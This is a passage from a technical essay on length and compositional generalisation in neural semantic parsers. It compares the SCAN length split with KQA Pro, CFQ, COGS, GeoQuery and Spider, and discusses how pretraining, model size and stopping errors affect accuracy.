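Wrong programs that return the right answer by luck also shrink the drop. If a fraction g of wrong programs do this on both splits, the share of wrong answers on each split is (1 − g) times the share of wrong programs. With g at 10%, a 12.69-point drop in correct answers would correspond to a 14.1-point drop in correct programs. The true value of g is unknown and could change with length. It is probably high for comparison questions, where a program meant to pick the taller of two people can use the wrong attribute and still choose the right person about half the time. This may partly explain why accuracy on comparison questions fell by only 1.90 points.

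### Measurements that would separate the causes

The most useful experiment would train two parsers on the same number of questions, include long programs in only the first parser's training set, and plot the accuracy of both at every program length. Researchers should test both parsers on the same questions and choose settings without using long programs. Greater difficulty, a different mix of questions and faulty annotations would then affect both curves. If the curves stay together up to the longest program length in the second parser's training set and separate beyond it, the gap measures how much accuracy the second parser loses because it wasn't trained on long programs.

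Each parser should be trained several times, because scores on this dataset can change by a few points for reasons unrelated to length. The BART parser that wrote KoPL scored 87.17% on the random split in the early version of the paper and 3.38 points higher in the final version, while the score of the parser that wrote SPARQL did not change.

Even the gap between the two curves would not be due to length alone, since long programs also contain combinations of neighbouring functions that never occur in short ones. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* tried to separate these influences on CFQ. It measured new combinations by compound divergence, which is how much the frequencies of combinations of parts differ between training and test. Across many splits, compound divergence predicted accuracy better than the difference in length did. But on a split by output length, models did worse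 than compound divergence alone would suggest, so length seems to have had a separate effect. Compound divergence could also be computed for KQA Pro, since its programs are public.

The other measurements take less work. Comparing the predicted programs with the reference programs function by function would show whether the mistakes on long programs are single slips, wrong qualifiers or missing branches, and would also give the value of g. Someone could check whether noise grows with length by reading the long validation questions that the parser from the random split gets wrong and counting the faulty annotations, as Nie and colleagues did for questions of all lengths. With c between 83% and 87%, there would be at most about 200 questions to read.

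## How the SCAN length split compares

Cao and colleagues modelled their productivity split partly on Lake and Baroni's experiment on SCAN, their dataset of navigation commands. Accuracy in that experiment fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, far more than the 12.69 points on KQA Pro. But SCAN's grammar is small enough to count every command, and the counts show that its length split mostly tests something other than length.

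### From a command to actions

SCAN's commands use 13 words and its outputs use six actions: WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP, LTURN (turn left) and RTURN (turn right). Each command has exactly one correct action sequence. Take this one from the length split's test set:

`jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice`

Anyone who knows the rules can work out the answer piece by piece.

| Piece | What it means | Actions |
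|---|---|---|
| jump around left | LTURN JUMP, four times over | 8 |
| … twice | the 8 actions again | 16 |
| walk opposite right | RTURN RTURN WALK | 3 |
| … thrice | those 3 actions three times | 9 |
| … and … | the 16 actions, then the 9 | 25 |

"After" works like "and" but reverses the order, so "jump after walk" means WALK JUMP.

Unlike BART on KQA Pro, a network trained on SCAN has to write out the result of carrying out the command. If the command is to do something three times, the network must output the actions for it three times and then stop. Each action is one token, so program length equals the number of output tokens.

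A SCAN command is either a single phrase or two phrases joined by "and" or "after". A phrase consists of a verb, usually a direction such as "left", "opposite left" or "around left", and sometimes "twice" or "thrice". The grammar allows 102 phrases, which makes 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910 commands.

### The length split and its 2018 results

For the length split, Lake and Baroni trained on the 16,990 commands that need up to 22 actions and tested on the other 3,920, which need 24 to 48. No command needs exactly 23. For the random split, they trained on 80% of all commands and tested on the rest.

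Lake and Baroni used recurrent networks with no pretraining. These networks process a sequence one token at a time while updating a running memory. The researchers tried 180 versions that differed in type, size and other settings, and trained each five times. The best version for the random split got 99.8% of commands right, and the best for the length split got 20.8%. The version they judged best overall scored 99.7% on the random split and 13.8% on the length split, a drop of 85.9 points.

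The model handled long commands well when its training data included them. In the random split, about 780 of the 4,182 test commands need 24 actions or more. The best overall version scored 99.7%, so it got only about 13 test commands wrong. Even if all 13 were long, it got more than 98% of the long commands right. This control, which KQA Pro lacks, shows that almost the whole drop on SCAN comes from leaving long commands out of training.

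Lake and Baroni also found that, for almost every mistake, the network gave its own output a higher probability than the correct one, so failure to select the most probable output explained few of the errors. Giving the networks the correct output length fixed only some of the mistakes.

The few successes were almost all on the shortest outputs in the test set, and accuracy fell sharply between 25 and 26 actions. The best overall version of the network also succeeded only on commands of eight or nine words, the longest in SCAN. Lake and Baroni pointed out that the longest outputs in training always belong to commands of these lengths, so the network succeeded where the test most resembled its training. This is correct, but there is a more specific explanation in the grammar.

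### The construction missing from training

"Jump around left" takes eight actions, so "jump around left thrice" takes 24 all by itself. The same is true of "walk", "look" and "run", and of "around right". As Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, pointed out, the training set therefore contains no example of this construction, while about 80% of the test commands contain it. The exact figure from the grammar is 3,144 out of 3,920. ("Turn around left thrice" takes only 12 actions, so the networks do train on that.)

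A learner who had worked out the rules would have no trouble with "jump around left thrice", because the training set has plenty of examples of "jump around left" and of "thrice" after other phrases. Leaving out the combination is a reasonable test of systematicity. But the split is presented as a length test, and a low score on it doesn't show whether the network failed because of the longer output or the unseen combination.

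Only the remaining 776 test commands measure the effect of length without the missing construction. Each joins two phrases that both occur in training, as the worked example does, and has eight or nine words and needs between 24 and 32 actions. These commands make up 98% of the test commands with 24 actions and 57% of those with 25, but none of those with 26 or 27. A network that could handle everything except the missing construction would therefore show both patterns that Lake and Baroni noticed.

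Newman and colleagues divided SCAN again at ten higher cutoffs, so that training included some examples of the construction. *The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) then tested several transformers at the same cutoffs. The table shows the first five cutoffs. Its second and third columns follow from SCAN's grammar, and the accuracies are medians over five training runs. The transformer in the last column uses the same weights in every layer and encodes the distances between tokens instead of their absolute positions.

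| Longest output in training | Training commands with the construction | Test commands without it (%) | Recurrent network's accuracy (%) | Transformer's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 (standard split) | 0 | 19.8 | 16 | 20 |
| 24 | 8 | 12.5 | 8 | 12 |
| 25 | 200 | 6.1 | 26 | 71 |
| 26 | 712 | 7.3 | 61 | 100 |
| 27 | 1,160 | 8.8 | 72 | 100 |

At the first two cutoffs, the transformer's accuracy is almost exactly the share of test commands that lack the construction. Csordás and colleagues don't report separate scores for commands with and without it, but the transformer very probably got nearly all the commands without it right and nearly all the others wrong. Once training included 712 examples of the construction, the transformer got every test command right, up to 48 actions. Length was therefore hardly an obstacle for this network, and its 20% accuracy on the standard split is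 a failure of systematicity.

The recurrent network also improved, even though raising the cutoff makes the remaining test commands longer on average. Its accuracy never reached 100%, and at cutoffs above 27 it varied between 45% and 85%.

Some other designs handle length worse. When Csordás and colleagues gave their transformers absolute positions, accuracy was at most 36% at every cutoff. A convolutional network, which processes a sequence through overlapping windows, scored close to 0% on the standard split. In *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, Dessì and Baroni (2019) suggested that this was because the network had learned nothing about positions beyond the training lengths.

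Researchers still use the standard split, and pretrained models still do badly on it. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, fine-tuned two language models with seven to eight billion parameters, more than 50 times as many as BART-base. Llama 3.1 scored 11.88% and Qwen 2.5 scored 18.41%. Adding reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its whole output instead of training it token by token, raised the scores to between 18.49% and 23.44%. These scores are all below or just above 19.8%, which a model would score by getting every command right except those that use the missing construction. Without a breakdown by construction, we can't tell which commands the models got right.

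The split is not unsolvable. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on every SCAN split for a specialised system.

### Nested operations in PCFG SET

SCAN is also limited as a test of productivity because its grammar has no recursion. One can't repeat a command that already says "twice", or join a third phrase to a pair. No command has more than nine words or more than four levels of nesting (a verb, a direction, a repetition and a conjunction). The training set already contains commands with all four, such as "jump around left twice and walk", so the length split makes the outputs longer without nesting the commands more deeply. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes the split as testing "a form of productivity". *Making Transformers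 Solve Compositional Tasks* (2021) also classes it as a productivity test, but notes that SCAN as a whole demands a good deal of systematicity.

PCFG SET, the string-editing task that Hupkes and colleagues designed, does have recursion, since any of its ten functions can take another's output as its input. Here is one of their examples:

`append swap F G H , repeat I J`

`swap` exchanges the first and last symbols of F G H, which gives H G F. `repeat` turns I J into I J I J. `append` joins the two results into H G F I J I J, which the network has to write. The expression can grow without limit, for example by putting `reverse` in front of it and then `echo` in front of that. In practice, Hupkes and colleagues adjusted the grammar's probabilities so that the lengths and depths of the inputs resembled those of English sentences.

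Their productivity test makes the inputs deeper as well as longer:

| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 81,000 | 11,000 |
| Functions | 1 to 8, average 4.3 | 9 to 35, average 11.5 |
| Nesting depth | 1 to 8, average 3.9 | 4 to 17, average 8.2 |

The training and test inputs overlap in depth because functions can sit side by side instead of inside one another. Still, the average test input is about twice as deep as the average training input, unlike in SCAN. With only ten functions and 81,000 training examples, the training data almost certainly included every function applied directly to the output of every other, so the test is unlikely to have a gap as simple as SCAN's missing construction.

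The transformer's drop of 42 points was the smallest of the three that Hupkes and colleagues measured. A convolutional network's accuracy fell from 85% to 31%, and a recurrent network's from 79% to 30%. Unseen length explains less of these two drops than of the transformer's, because both networks did about as badly on long inputs even when their training had included some. Much of their drop is due to the difficulty of long inputs in general. On SCAN, by contrast, the recurrent network had almost no trouble with long commands after training on them.

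The size of the drop also depends on how researchers set up the network. Csordás and colleagues raised a transformer's accuracy on the productivity test from 50% to 85% by changing its settings and how it represents positions, still without pretraining. They warn that one can't predict such improvements from accuracy on a random split, where good and bad configurations do about equally well.

### Longer outputs from familiar commands in gSCAN

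*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduces gSCAN, which pairs each command, such as "walk to the small red circle", with a grid containing an agent and several objects. The correct actions depend on where the objects are, so, unlike in SCAN, the same command can need a few actions or dozens.

The length test uses a grid of 12 by 12 cells. The training set has 180,301 examples that need up to 15 actions, and the test set has 37,784 that need up to 47. Training includes every possible command, so the test contains no new wording. Its examples need more actions for other reasons, such as a target that is further away.

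Ruis and colleagues trained a recurrent network, combined with a convolutional one that processes the grid, on examples needing at most 15 actions. It got 94.98% of new examples up to that length right, but only 2.10% of longer ones. Accuracy was 19.32% at 16 actions, 1.71% at 17, and below 1% from 18 onwards. Unseen combinations of words can't explain the drop.

Even so, the longer examples differ from the training examples in more than length. "While spinning" makes the agent turn four times before each step, so every cell takes five actions. In training, an agent that spins can cover three cells at most. In the test, the network must continue this pattern over distances at which it has never seen an agent spin, though a person would probably find the continuation obvious.

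### SCAN and KQA Pro side by side

The table compares Lake and Baroni's experiment with that of Cao and colleagues. The KQA Pro lengths are estimates because the exact cutoff is unpublished.

| | SCAN length split | KQA Pro productivity split |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of length | actions in the output | probably functions in the program |
| Training set | 16,990 commands, up to 22 actions | 106,182 questions with short programs |
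| Test set | 3,920 commands, 24 to 48 actions | 5,899 questions with long programs |
| How far the test goes | up to 2.2 times the longest training output | mostly up to twice the longest training program |
| Deeper nesting in the test | no | probably, for many programs |
| Wording | artificial | human rewrites of generated questions |
| Model | recurrent networks trained from scratch | BART-base, pretrained |
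| Validation set of long examples | no | yes |
| Score | exact match | answer accuracy |
| Random split | 99.7% (best overall network) | 90.55% |
| Length or productivity split | 13.8% (same network) | 77.86% |
| Accuracy drop | 85.9 points | 12.69 points |

Leaving long examples out of training accounts for at least 84 points of SCAN's 85.9-point drop, but probably only three to nine points of the drop on KQA Pro. Because this effect makes up a different share of each drop, dividing one by the other doesn't show that BART generalises to longer programs almost seven times as well as the older networks.

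Even these smaller parts are not equivalent, because they depend on what else disappears from training along with the long examples. On SCAN, the length split also removes a construction that four-fifths of the test commands need. Moving the cutoff from 22 to 26 actions raises the same kind of transformer's accuracy from 20% to 100%, so the same dataset and design can produce a large drop or none. Cao and colleagues don't report how many of their long programs contain a combination of functions that is missing from the short ones. Their generator builds long questions by replacing a name with a description, which suggests that most of the pieces also appear in the short programs, but confirming this would require a count.

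Doubling the output length also requires different skills in SCAN and KoPL. In SCAN, adding the word "thrice" to "jump around left" adds 16 actions to the output, and the network has to keep count while it repeatedly writes the same two actions. In a KoPL program, an extra function usually corresponds to something in the question, such as a relation or a date, so the parser has more to translate but rarely has to count repetitions.

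The scoring also widens the gap between the two drops. An average test command in SCAN needs about 30 actions, and a single wrong one makes the whole output wrong. This is fair because each command has only one correct sequence, but it means a model can't get credit by luck, as it can with KQA Pro's answer accuracy.

Cao and colleagues could also use long programs to choose between versions of their parser, whereas SCAN has no validation set of long commands. Such choices can greatly affect accuracy. On COGS, a dataset of English sentences paired with logical formulas, the original researchers stopped training early based on performance on examples like those in the training set, and their transformer scored 35% on the generalisation test. Csordás and colleagues ran the same code without early stopping and got 65%.

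The most obvious difference is that BART was pretrained and the 2018 networks were not. Pretraining may well have helped on KQA Pro, where a parser has to understand questions in people's own words. But it can't fully explain the smaller drop, because Fu and Liu's much larger pretrained models still scored below 24% on SCAN. Finding out what pretraining contributes requires comparing models with and without it on the same split.

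## What pretraining and model size change

To measure what pretraining contributes, one can train the same network from its pretrained weights and from random ones, then test both on the same split. Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020) did this on SCAN in *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, using T5, a pretrained encoder-decoder model like BART. T5 comes in five sizes, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, and they also trained the smallest from scratch.

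### Better with new words, worse with longer outputs

The table gives exact-match accuracy in per cent. For the "jump" column, the training set contains "jump" only as a command by itself, and the test set uses it in phrases such as "jump twice". For the next two columns, the training set leaves out every phrase in which "opposite right" or "around right" follows a verb. The last column is for CFQ, the dataset of generated questions from *Measuring Compositional Generalization*.

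| Model | Parameters | "Jump" | "Opposite right" | "Around right" | SCAN length split | CFQ, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small, no pretraining | 60 million | 1.4 | 30.5 | 5.3 | 19.4 | 21.4 |
| T5-small | 60 million | 84.1 | 58.2 | 31.8 | 10.9 | 28.0 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 99.5 | 99.2 | 33.2 | 14.4 | 31.2 |
| T5-large | 770 million | 98.3 | 100.0 | 46.8 | 5.2 | 34.8 |
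| T5-3B | 3 billion | 99.0 | 90.0 | 27.4 | 3.3 | 40.2 |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 98.3 | 99.1 | 49.2 | 2.0 | 40.9 |

Pretraining raised T5-small's accuracy on the "jump" split from near zero to 84.1%, and it helped on most of the other splits that hold out words or phrases. On the length split, it lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on average. This gap mostly widened as the commands and their outputs got longer, and the three largest models did even worse than pretrained T5-small.

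These low scores mean something different from the 20% that Csordás and colleagues' transformer got. Only 19.8% of the commands in this test set avoid the construction missing from training ("jump around left thrice" and its relatives). T5-small without pretraining scored 19.4%, so it probably got nearly all of those commands right and nearly all the others wrong. With pretraining, it can't have got more than 55% of them right, and T5-11B can't have got more than about 10%. The commands in question differ from the training commands mainly in needing a few more actions. The large pretrained models therefore failed at length itself, on top of whatever trouble they had with the missing construction. (For sizes above T5-base, each SCAN figure in the table except those for CFQ comes from a single training run.)

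Furrer and colleagues suggest that pretraining mainly helps a model substitute similar words and phrases for one another. During pretraining, a model learns similar internal representations for words that people use in similar ways. If its representation of "jump" is close to that of "walk", a model that has learned "walk twice" can handle "jump twice" with little extra learning. This would explain why the gains were largest when the test required swapping a single word. Such substitutions don't make a longer output easier to produce. Furrer and colleagues left open whether pretraining actively harms a model's ability to build larger constructions from known ones.

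### Compound divergence and the limits of the gains on CFQ

CFQ contains 239,357 questions such as "Did Dianna Rhodes's spouse produce Soldier Blue?", each with a SPARQL query. A program generated them from 443 rules and recorded which rules it used for each question. Researchers can therefore count the combinations of rules in any training and test set and calculate how much the combinations in the two sets differ.

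*Measuring Compositional Generalization* calls the individual rules atoms and their combinations compounds. If a compound k makes up a share pₖ of all compounds in training and qₖ of those in the test, the compound divergence is

1 − (p₁^0.1 × q₁^0.9 + p₂^0.1 × q₂^0.9 + …)

It is 0 if both sets have the same compounds in the same proportions, and 1 if they have none in common. For a small example with KoPL, suppose we ignore the arguments and count only pairs of neighbouring functions as compounds. The training questions are about the heights of LeBron James, LeBron James Jr. and LeBron James Jr.'s father. The test question is about the height of LeBron James Jr.'s father's father.

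| Pair of functions | Share in training | Share in test | p^0.1 × q^0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Find` → `QueryAttr` | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| `Find` → `Relate` | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.324 |
| `Relate` → `QueryAttr` | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.324 |
| `Relate` → `Relate` | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.648, so the divergence is 0.35. If `Relate` → `Relate` made up just 1% of the pairs in training, the divergence would fall to 0.12. The small exponent on the training share has this effect on purpose, since it matters much more whether a model has met a combination at all than how often. (The version for CFQ also counts larger combinations, and weights them so that overlapping ones don't count twice.)

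Across different splits of CFQ, compound divergence explained between 81% and 88% of the variation in accuracy, while the difference in length explained between 11% and 22%. The hardest splits, called MCD splits, maximise compound divergence, to about 0.7, while keeping atoms in nearly the same proportions in the training and test sets. Three networks without pretraining scored at least 97% on a random split of CFQ and below 20% on the MCD splits.

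The CFQ column in the first table gives average accuracy on the MCD splits. Both pretraining and size helped, and T5-11B reached almost twice the score of the small network without pretraining. But the MCD splits also put somewhat longer examples in the test set, and Furrer and colleagues broke down T5-small's results on one of them by length. Pretraining made T5-small somewhat better at recombining familiar pieces, but only at lengths that occurred in training. On examples longer than any in training, accuracy was zero with and without pretraining.

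### Pretraining on other languages, code and proteins

If pretraining works by teaching a model which English words are alike, pretraining on other material should not help with English commands. Orhan (2021) tested this in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, using SCAN and COGS, the dataset of English sentences and logical formulas. The models in the table are all about the size of T5-base, and each figure is an average over at least three runs.

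| Pretraining data | SCAN, "jump" (%) | SCAN, average of seven splits (%) | SCAN length split (%) | COGS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0 | 43.3 | 7.5 | 32.3 |
| mainly English text | 93.6 | 65.2 | 13.5 | 83.3 |
| 101 languages, under 5% English | 9.7 | 56.1 | 10.7 | 83.4 |
| mainly programming languages | 5.2 | 66.4 | 5.0 | 82.6 |
| protein sequences | 0.0 | 32.5 | 11.6 | 16.1 |

On average, pretraining on code helped about as much as pretraining on English. A smaller model that had learned only to translate German into French also improved, from 59.4% to 70.6% on SCAN and from 62.7% to 83.4% on COGS. Orhan therefore doubts that the substitution hypothesis is the main explanation.

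The "jump" results fit the hypothesis better. Swapping one English word for another should help most on this split, and the model with English pretraining did far better on it than the others in the table. The German-to-French model is harder to explain, since its accuracy on "jump" rose from 2.9% to 62.7%. Substitution is probably one benefit of English pretraining, but other kinds of pretraining must help in other ways.

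English pretraining raised accuracy on the length split by six points in Orhan's experiments, contradicting the results of Furrer and colleagues. The two experiments used different sizes of T5 for this comparison and trained them differently. Orhan's protein model also beat the code model on this split, despite doing worse on almost everything else. A network seems unlikely to learn more about composing commands from proteins than from code, so differences between such low scores may reflect training details more than compositional ability. The drop in accuracy with model size is more consistent. When Orhan increased model size to three billion parameters, accuracy on the length split fell from 13.5% to 8.3% for the English model and from 10.7% to 5.1% for the multilingual model.

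Existing models differ in more than their pretraining data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the data's effect. To avoid this problem, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) pretrained their own 374-million-parameter models in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* They varied the share of code in the data from 0% to 90% while keeping the total at 132 billion tokens, and repeated each run with five random seeds. In a second series, they kept the amount of English fixed and added code.

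They then fine-tuned the models on COGS. Its hardest test sentences put a familiar structure in a new position. For example, a phrase like "on the mat" might modify the subject, when in training such phrases modified only objects. With a simplified output notation, the trend line for accuracy on these sentences rises by about 15 points between no code and all code. In the original notation, accuracy stayed near zero whatever the share of code. More code didn't make the models better at balancing parentheses, so Petty and colleagues attribute the gain to better generalisation about which arguments go where. But more code lowered accuracy on turning active English sentences into passive ones.

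KoPL programs look more like code than like English, so a parser pretrained on more code might do better on KQA Pro. It is less clear that it would do better on longer programs, because Petty and colleagues had no length split and the code model in Orhan's experiment did badly on SCAN's length split.

More pretraining can help models generalise to longer inputs in some settings. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) reports experiments with SmolLM-360M, a small language model with published copies from many stages of pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned copies from between 160,000 and 2.56 million pretraining steps on synthetic tasks, including one about mazes, and tested them on longer inputs. Copies with more pretraining generalised better. The researchers' explanation is that ordinary text and code contain long-range structure, and that a model can apply what it learned from long examples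 of one task to a related task it has trained on only with short examples. Unrelated tasks gave no such benefit, which may partly explain why results on SCAN are so different.

### Questions that people wrote

SCAN and CFQ have artificial wording. Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, tested T5 on two datasets of human-written questions, partly to evaluate NQG-T5, their parser that combines T5 with an explicit grammar. GeoQuery has 880 questions about the geography of the United States. For example, "which state has the highest peak in the country" becomes:

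`answer(intersection(state, loc_1(highest(place))))`

Spider contains questions about many different databases, and the model has to translate each question into a query in SQL, the standard database language. Shaw and colleagues included the database's table and column names in the input, and used the same databases for training and testing.

| Dataset and model | Ordinary split (%) | Length split (%) | Drop (points) |
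|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery, T5-Base | 92.9 | 39.1 | 53.8 |
| GeoQuery, T5-3B | 93.2 | 36.8 | 56.4 |
| Spider, T5-Base | 82.0 | 49.0 | 33.0 |
| Spider, T5-3B | 85.6 | 56.7 | 28.9 |

GeoQuery's ordinary split is the dataset's standard one, which has 600 training questions, while its length split has 440. This difference probably matters little, because T5-Base also scored 91.1% on a random split. Spider's ordinary split is random. Its length split sorts examples by question length, so the SQL query for a test question may well be no longer than those in training.

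The larger model did better on Spider's length split, by 7.7 points, and worse on GeoQuery's, by 2.3 points. The GeoQuery difference is ten questions out of 440 and could be chance. On SCAN's length split, the smaller model scored 14.4% and the larger 3.3%, so of the three datasets only Spider shows a benefit from size.

Even on Spider, the benefit of a larger model may have little to do with length. T5-3B was also better on the random split, and it scored 70.0% to T5-Base's 57.1% on the dataset's usual test, which uses databases not seen in training. That test requires a model to match everyday wording to unfamiliar table and column names, and the larger model is evidently better at this. KQA Pro's parser must similarly match wording to relations and qualifiers, so a larger parser might raise the 77.86% accuracy without composing long programs any better.

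### Symbols that never occur in training

Putting the longest examples in the test set can remove things from training that are unrelated to length. In the simplest case, a symbol such as a function or column name occurs only in long examples, and a model may fail because it has never seen that symbol. Shaw and colleagues counted how often this happens and calculated compound divergence for each split, using combinations of symbols in the output.

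| Split | T5-Base accuracy (%) | Test examples with an unseen symbol (%) | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery, random | 91.1 | 1.4 | 0.03 |
| GeoQuery, new templates | 87.0 | 0.9 | 0.07 |
| GeoQuery, high divergence | 54.3 | 0 | 0.19 |
| GeoQuery, length | 39.1 | 4.3 | 0.17 |
| Spider, random | 82.0 | 6.2 | 0.03 |
| Spider, high divergence | 60.9 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Spider, new templates | 59.2 | 30.3 | 0.08 |
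| Spider, length | 49.0 | 27.4 | 0.08 |

(A template is what remains of a program after removing specific names or values. In the "new templates" splits, no template occurs in both training and test.)

On GeoQuery, unseen symbols account for at most 4.3 points of the drop of more than 50. On Spider they probably don't account for most of the drop, though in principle they could. In the template split, T5-Base got 53.9% of the examples with an unseen symbol right and 61.6% of the others. If the gap is the same in the length split, unseen symbols lower accuracy there by only about two points. The gap is presumably small because the input lists the table and column names, so a model can copy a name it never saw in training.

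The table also allows a rough comparison between the effects of new combinations and greater length. Spider's length split has the same compound divergence as its template split and slightly fewer unseen symbols, yet accuracy is ten points lower. GeoQuery's length split has less divergence than its high-divergence split, yet accuracy is 15 points lower. So greater length seems to lower accuracy beyond the effect of the recombination that comes with it. It is unclear how much of this is due to training only on short examples, because Shaw and colleagues did not test T5 on long questions after training it on other long questions. They did observe that T5's outputs on the length splits were not much longer than the longest outputs in training.

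### Small structures that never occur in training

A training set can contain every symbol and still lack a small group of neighbouring symbols that the test requires. Bogin, Gupta and Berant (2022), in *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard*, define a local structure as two to four connected symbols in a program's tree, such as a function and its argument or two neighbouring arguments. One of their test questions has this program:

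`or(gt(count(find(dog)), count(filter(white, find(animal)))), exists(find(dog)))`

The program checks whether there are more dogs than white animals, or whether there is a dog. The training set contained `or` and `exists`, but never `exists` directly inside `or`. Two sizes of T5 and two sizes of BART all wrote the program correctly up to the point where `exists` should come, then wrote something else.

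Bogin and colleagues used this idea to predict which test examples models would get right. Under their rule, an example is hard if it contains a local structure not seen in training, unless training includes a similar one. Two structures are similar if they differ in a single symbol and the two symbols occur in similar surroundings. For example, if `some` occurs inside `or` in training, `exists` inside `or` may not make an example hard. To score the rule, they measured how often it rated a randomly chosen example that a model got right as easier than a randomly chosen one that it got wrong. With the best structure size for each dataset, the rule scored 78% to 93%. A rule based on program length scored 43% to 55%, about the 50% expected from guessing.

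Bogin and colleagues split their data by templates or grammar rules, not by length, so few test programs are likely to have been longer than every training program. Their experiments show that length is a poor guide to difficulty within the usual range, but accuracy could still fall steeply beyond it.

They also tested the idea by removing structures from the training data of COVR, a synthetic dataset. Models averaged 94.6% on a template split. The average fell to 19.7% when the researchers held out particular pairs of a function and its argument along with all similar pairs, but it was 92.6% when about half of the similar pairs stayed in training. A single gap in the training data can therefore cause a drop comparable to SCAN's without any increase in length. The construction missing from SCAN's length split is a gap of this kind.

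On KQA Pro, the number of gaps depends on what counts as a symbol. KoPL's 27 functions can form at most 729 pairs of a function and its input, and its grammar rules out many of them. With 106,182 training programs, hardly any pair in the long programs is likely to be new. If textual arguments also count as symbols, there are far more possible pairs, and a long program could easily be the first to connect two particular relations. BART may still handle such pairs well if similar relations appeared in the same position in training. Counting both kinds of pair in the public programs would show how common these gaps are.

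### Larger models and different ways of using them

T5-3B's poor results on GeoQuery could have been specific to that model. In *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022) tested five sizes of T5 and three sizes of PaLM, a Google language model with up to 540 billion parameters. They used CFQ, COGS, GeoQuery and SMCalFlow-CS, a dataset of requests to a calendar assistant. GeoQuery and SMCalFlow-CS included length splits.

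They also compared three ways of adapting a model to a task. Fine-tuning changes all of the model's weights. Prompt tuning leaves those weights unchanged and trains a small number of extra parameters that act as part of the input. In-context learning involves no training. The model gets a few solved examples together with the question.

Larger fine-tuned models generally did no better than smaller ones, or did worse, on new combinations and longer programs, except on CFQ. Larger models benefited more from prompt tuning, which sometimes beat fine-tuning at the same size. In-context learning improved consistently with size, but on most splits even PaLM-540B did worse than a much smaller fine-tuned model.

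Qiu and colleagues found a likely reason in the models' errors. Larger fine-tuned models were better at the syntax of the output but more prone to repeating patterns from training. For "what river flows through m0" (m0 stands for a name), T5-11B wrote the function for a river's location instead of the function for what it passes through. In the training outputs, "river" came before the location function 51 times and before the correct function only four times. On that GeoQuery split, 72% of the model's errors replaced a sequence of three symbols with one that was more common in training. A model that relies on such patterns will have trouble with any program that departs from them, and fine-tuning on short programs gives it many chances to learn them.

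The length splits fit this account fairly well. On GeoQuery's length split, larger fine-tuned T5 models wrote shorter outputs on average, although the test required longer ones. With in-context learning, larger PaLM models wrote longer outputs. PaLM-540B, given examples chosen for their similarity to the question, scored 86.8% on GeoQuery's standard split and 52.7% on its length split. This 34.1-point drop is much smaller than the 53.8-point drop for fine-tuned T5-Base, but the comparison is rough because the PaLM scores come from development questions. On SMCalFlow-CS, PaLM-540B went from 60.1% to 16.1%, so in-context learning doesn't remove the problem, even though it leaves the weights unchanged. Qiu and colleagues ran each experiment once.

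More recent models have clearly improved on new combinations. In Fu and Liu's 2026 experiments, fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 averaged about 80% on CFQ's MCD splits, twice what T5-11B scored in 2020, despite having fewer parameters. On GeoQuery's length split, Fu and Liu report 43.2% for Llama, about four points above T5-Base's earlier score, and 28.2% for Qwen, about eleven points below it. Their two models are nearly the same size, so these results don't show how a larger model from either family would perform.

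The best evidence on the effect of BART's size comes from Bogin and colleagues, who fine-tuned both BART-Base, the size Cao and colleagues used on KQA Pro, and BART-Large. BART-Large scored between 0.9 points lower and 4.1 points higher than BART-Base, depending on the dataset. These tests used new combinations at mostly familiar lengths, where increasing model size has tended to help more than it has on length splits. Replacing BART-Base with BART-Large would therefore probably leave most of the KQA Pro drop in place.

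## Stopping too early and positions never seen

On length splits, many outputs are wrong because they end too soon. Shaw and colleagues found this pattern consistently in T5's errors. An output that ends early counts as wrong even if everything before that point is correct, so these errors may have little to do with combining operations.

### How a decoder stops

A decoder stops by picking the end-of-sequence token, which it scores against all the other tokens at every step. In training, an output of n tokens provides n steps where the right choice is to continue and one where it is to stop.

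These two SCAN commands differ only in their last word:

| Command | Actions | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| jump around left twice and walk opposite right twice | 22 | training set |
| jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice | 25 | test set |

Both commands produce the same first 22 actions, but at step 23 the correct token is end-of-sequence for the first command and RTURN for the second. A network that has learned what "thrice" means can tell the two cases apart. But no training output has more than 22 actions, so the correct token at step 23 in training is always end-of-sequence. The rule "end when the command is complete, and at step 23 at the latest" therefore fits the training data exactly as well as the correct rule.

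Length tests usually require a model to get both the content and the ending right. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), for example, trains networks on binary additions with fewer than 20 digits and tests them on longer ones, counting a sum as correct only if every digit and the end token are right.

### Telling the network when to stop

A length oracle gives the model the correct output length, which separates errors in stopping from errors in choosing actions. Lake and Baroni ignored any end-of-sequence token that came too early and took the network's next most probable action instead, until the output had the correct length. This raised the accuracy of their best network on the length split, which had 50 hidden units, from 20.8% to 60.2%. The network they judged best overall, which had two layers of 200 units, improved only from 13.8%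 to 23.6%. Even with the oracle, the first network's accuracy fell from 95.76% on commands needing 24 actions to 22.8% on those needing 48.

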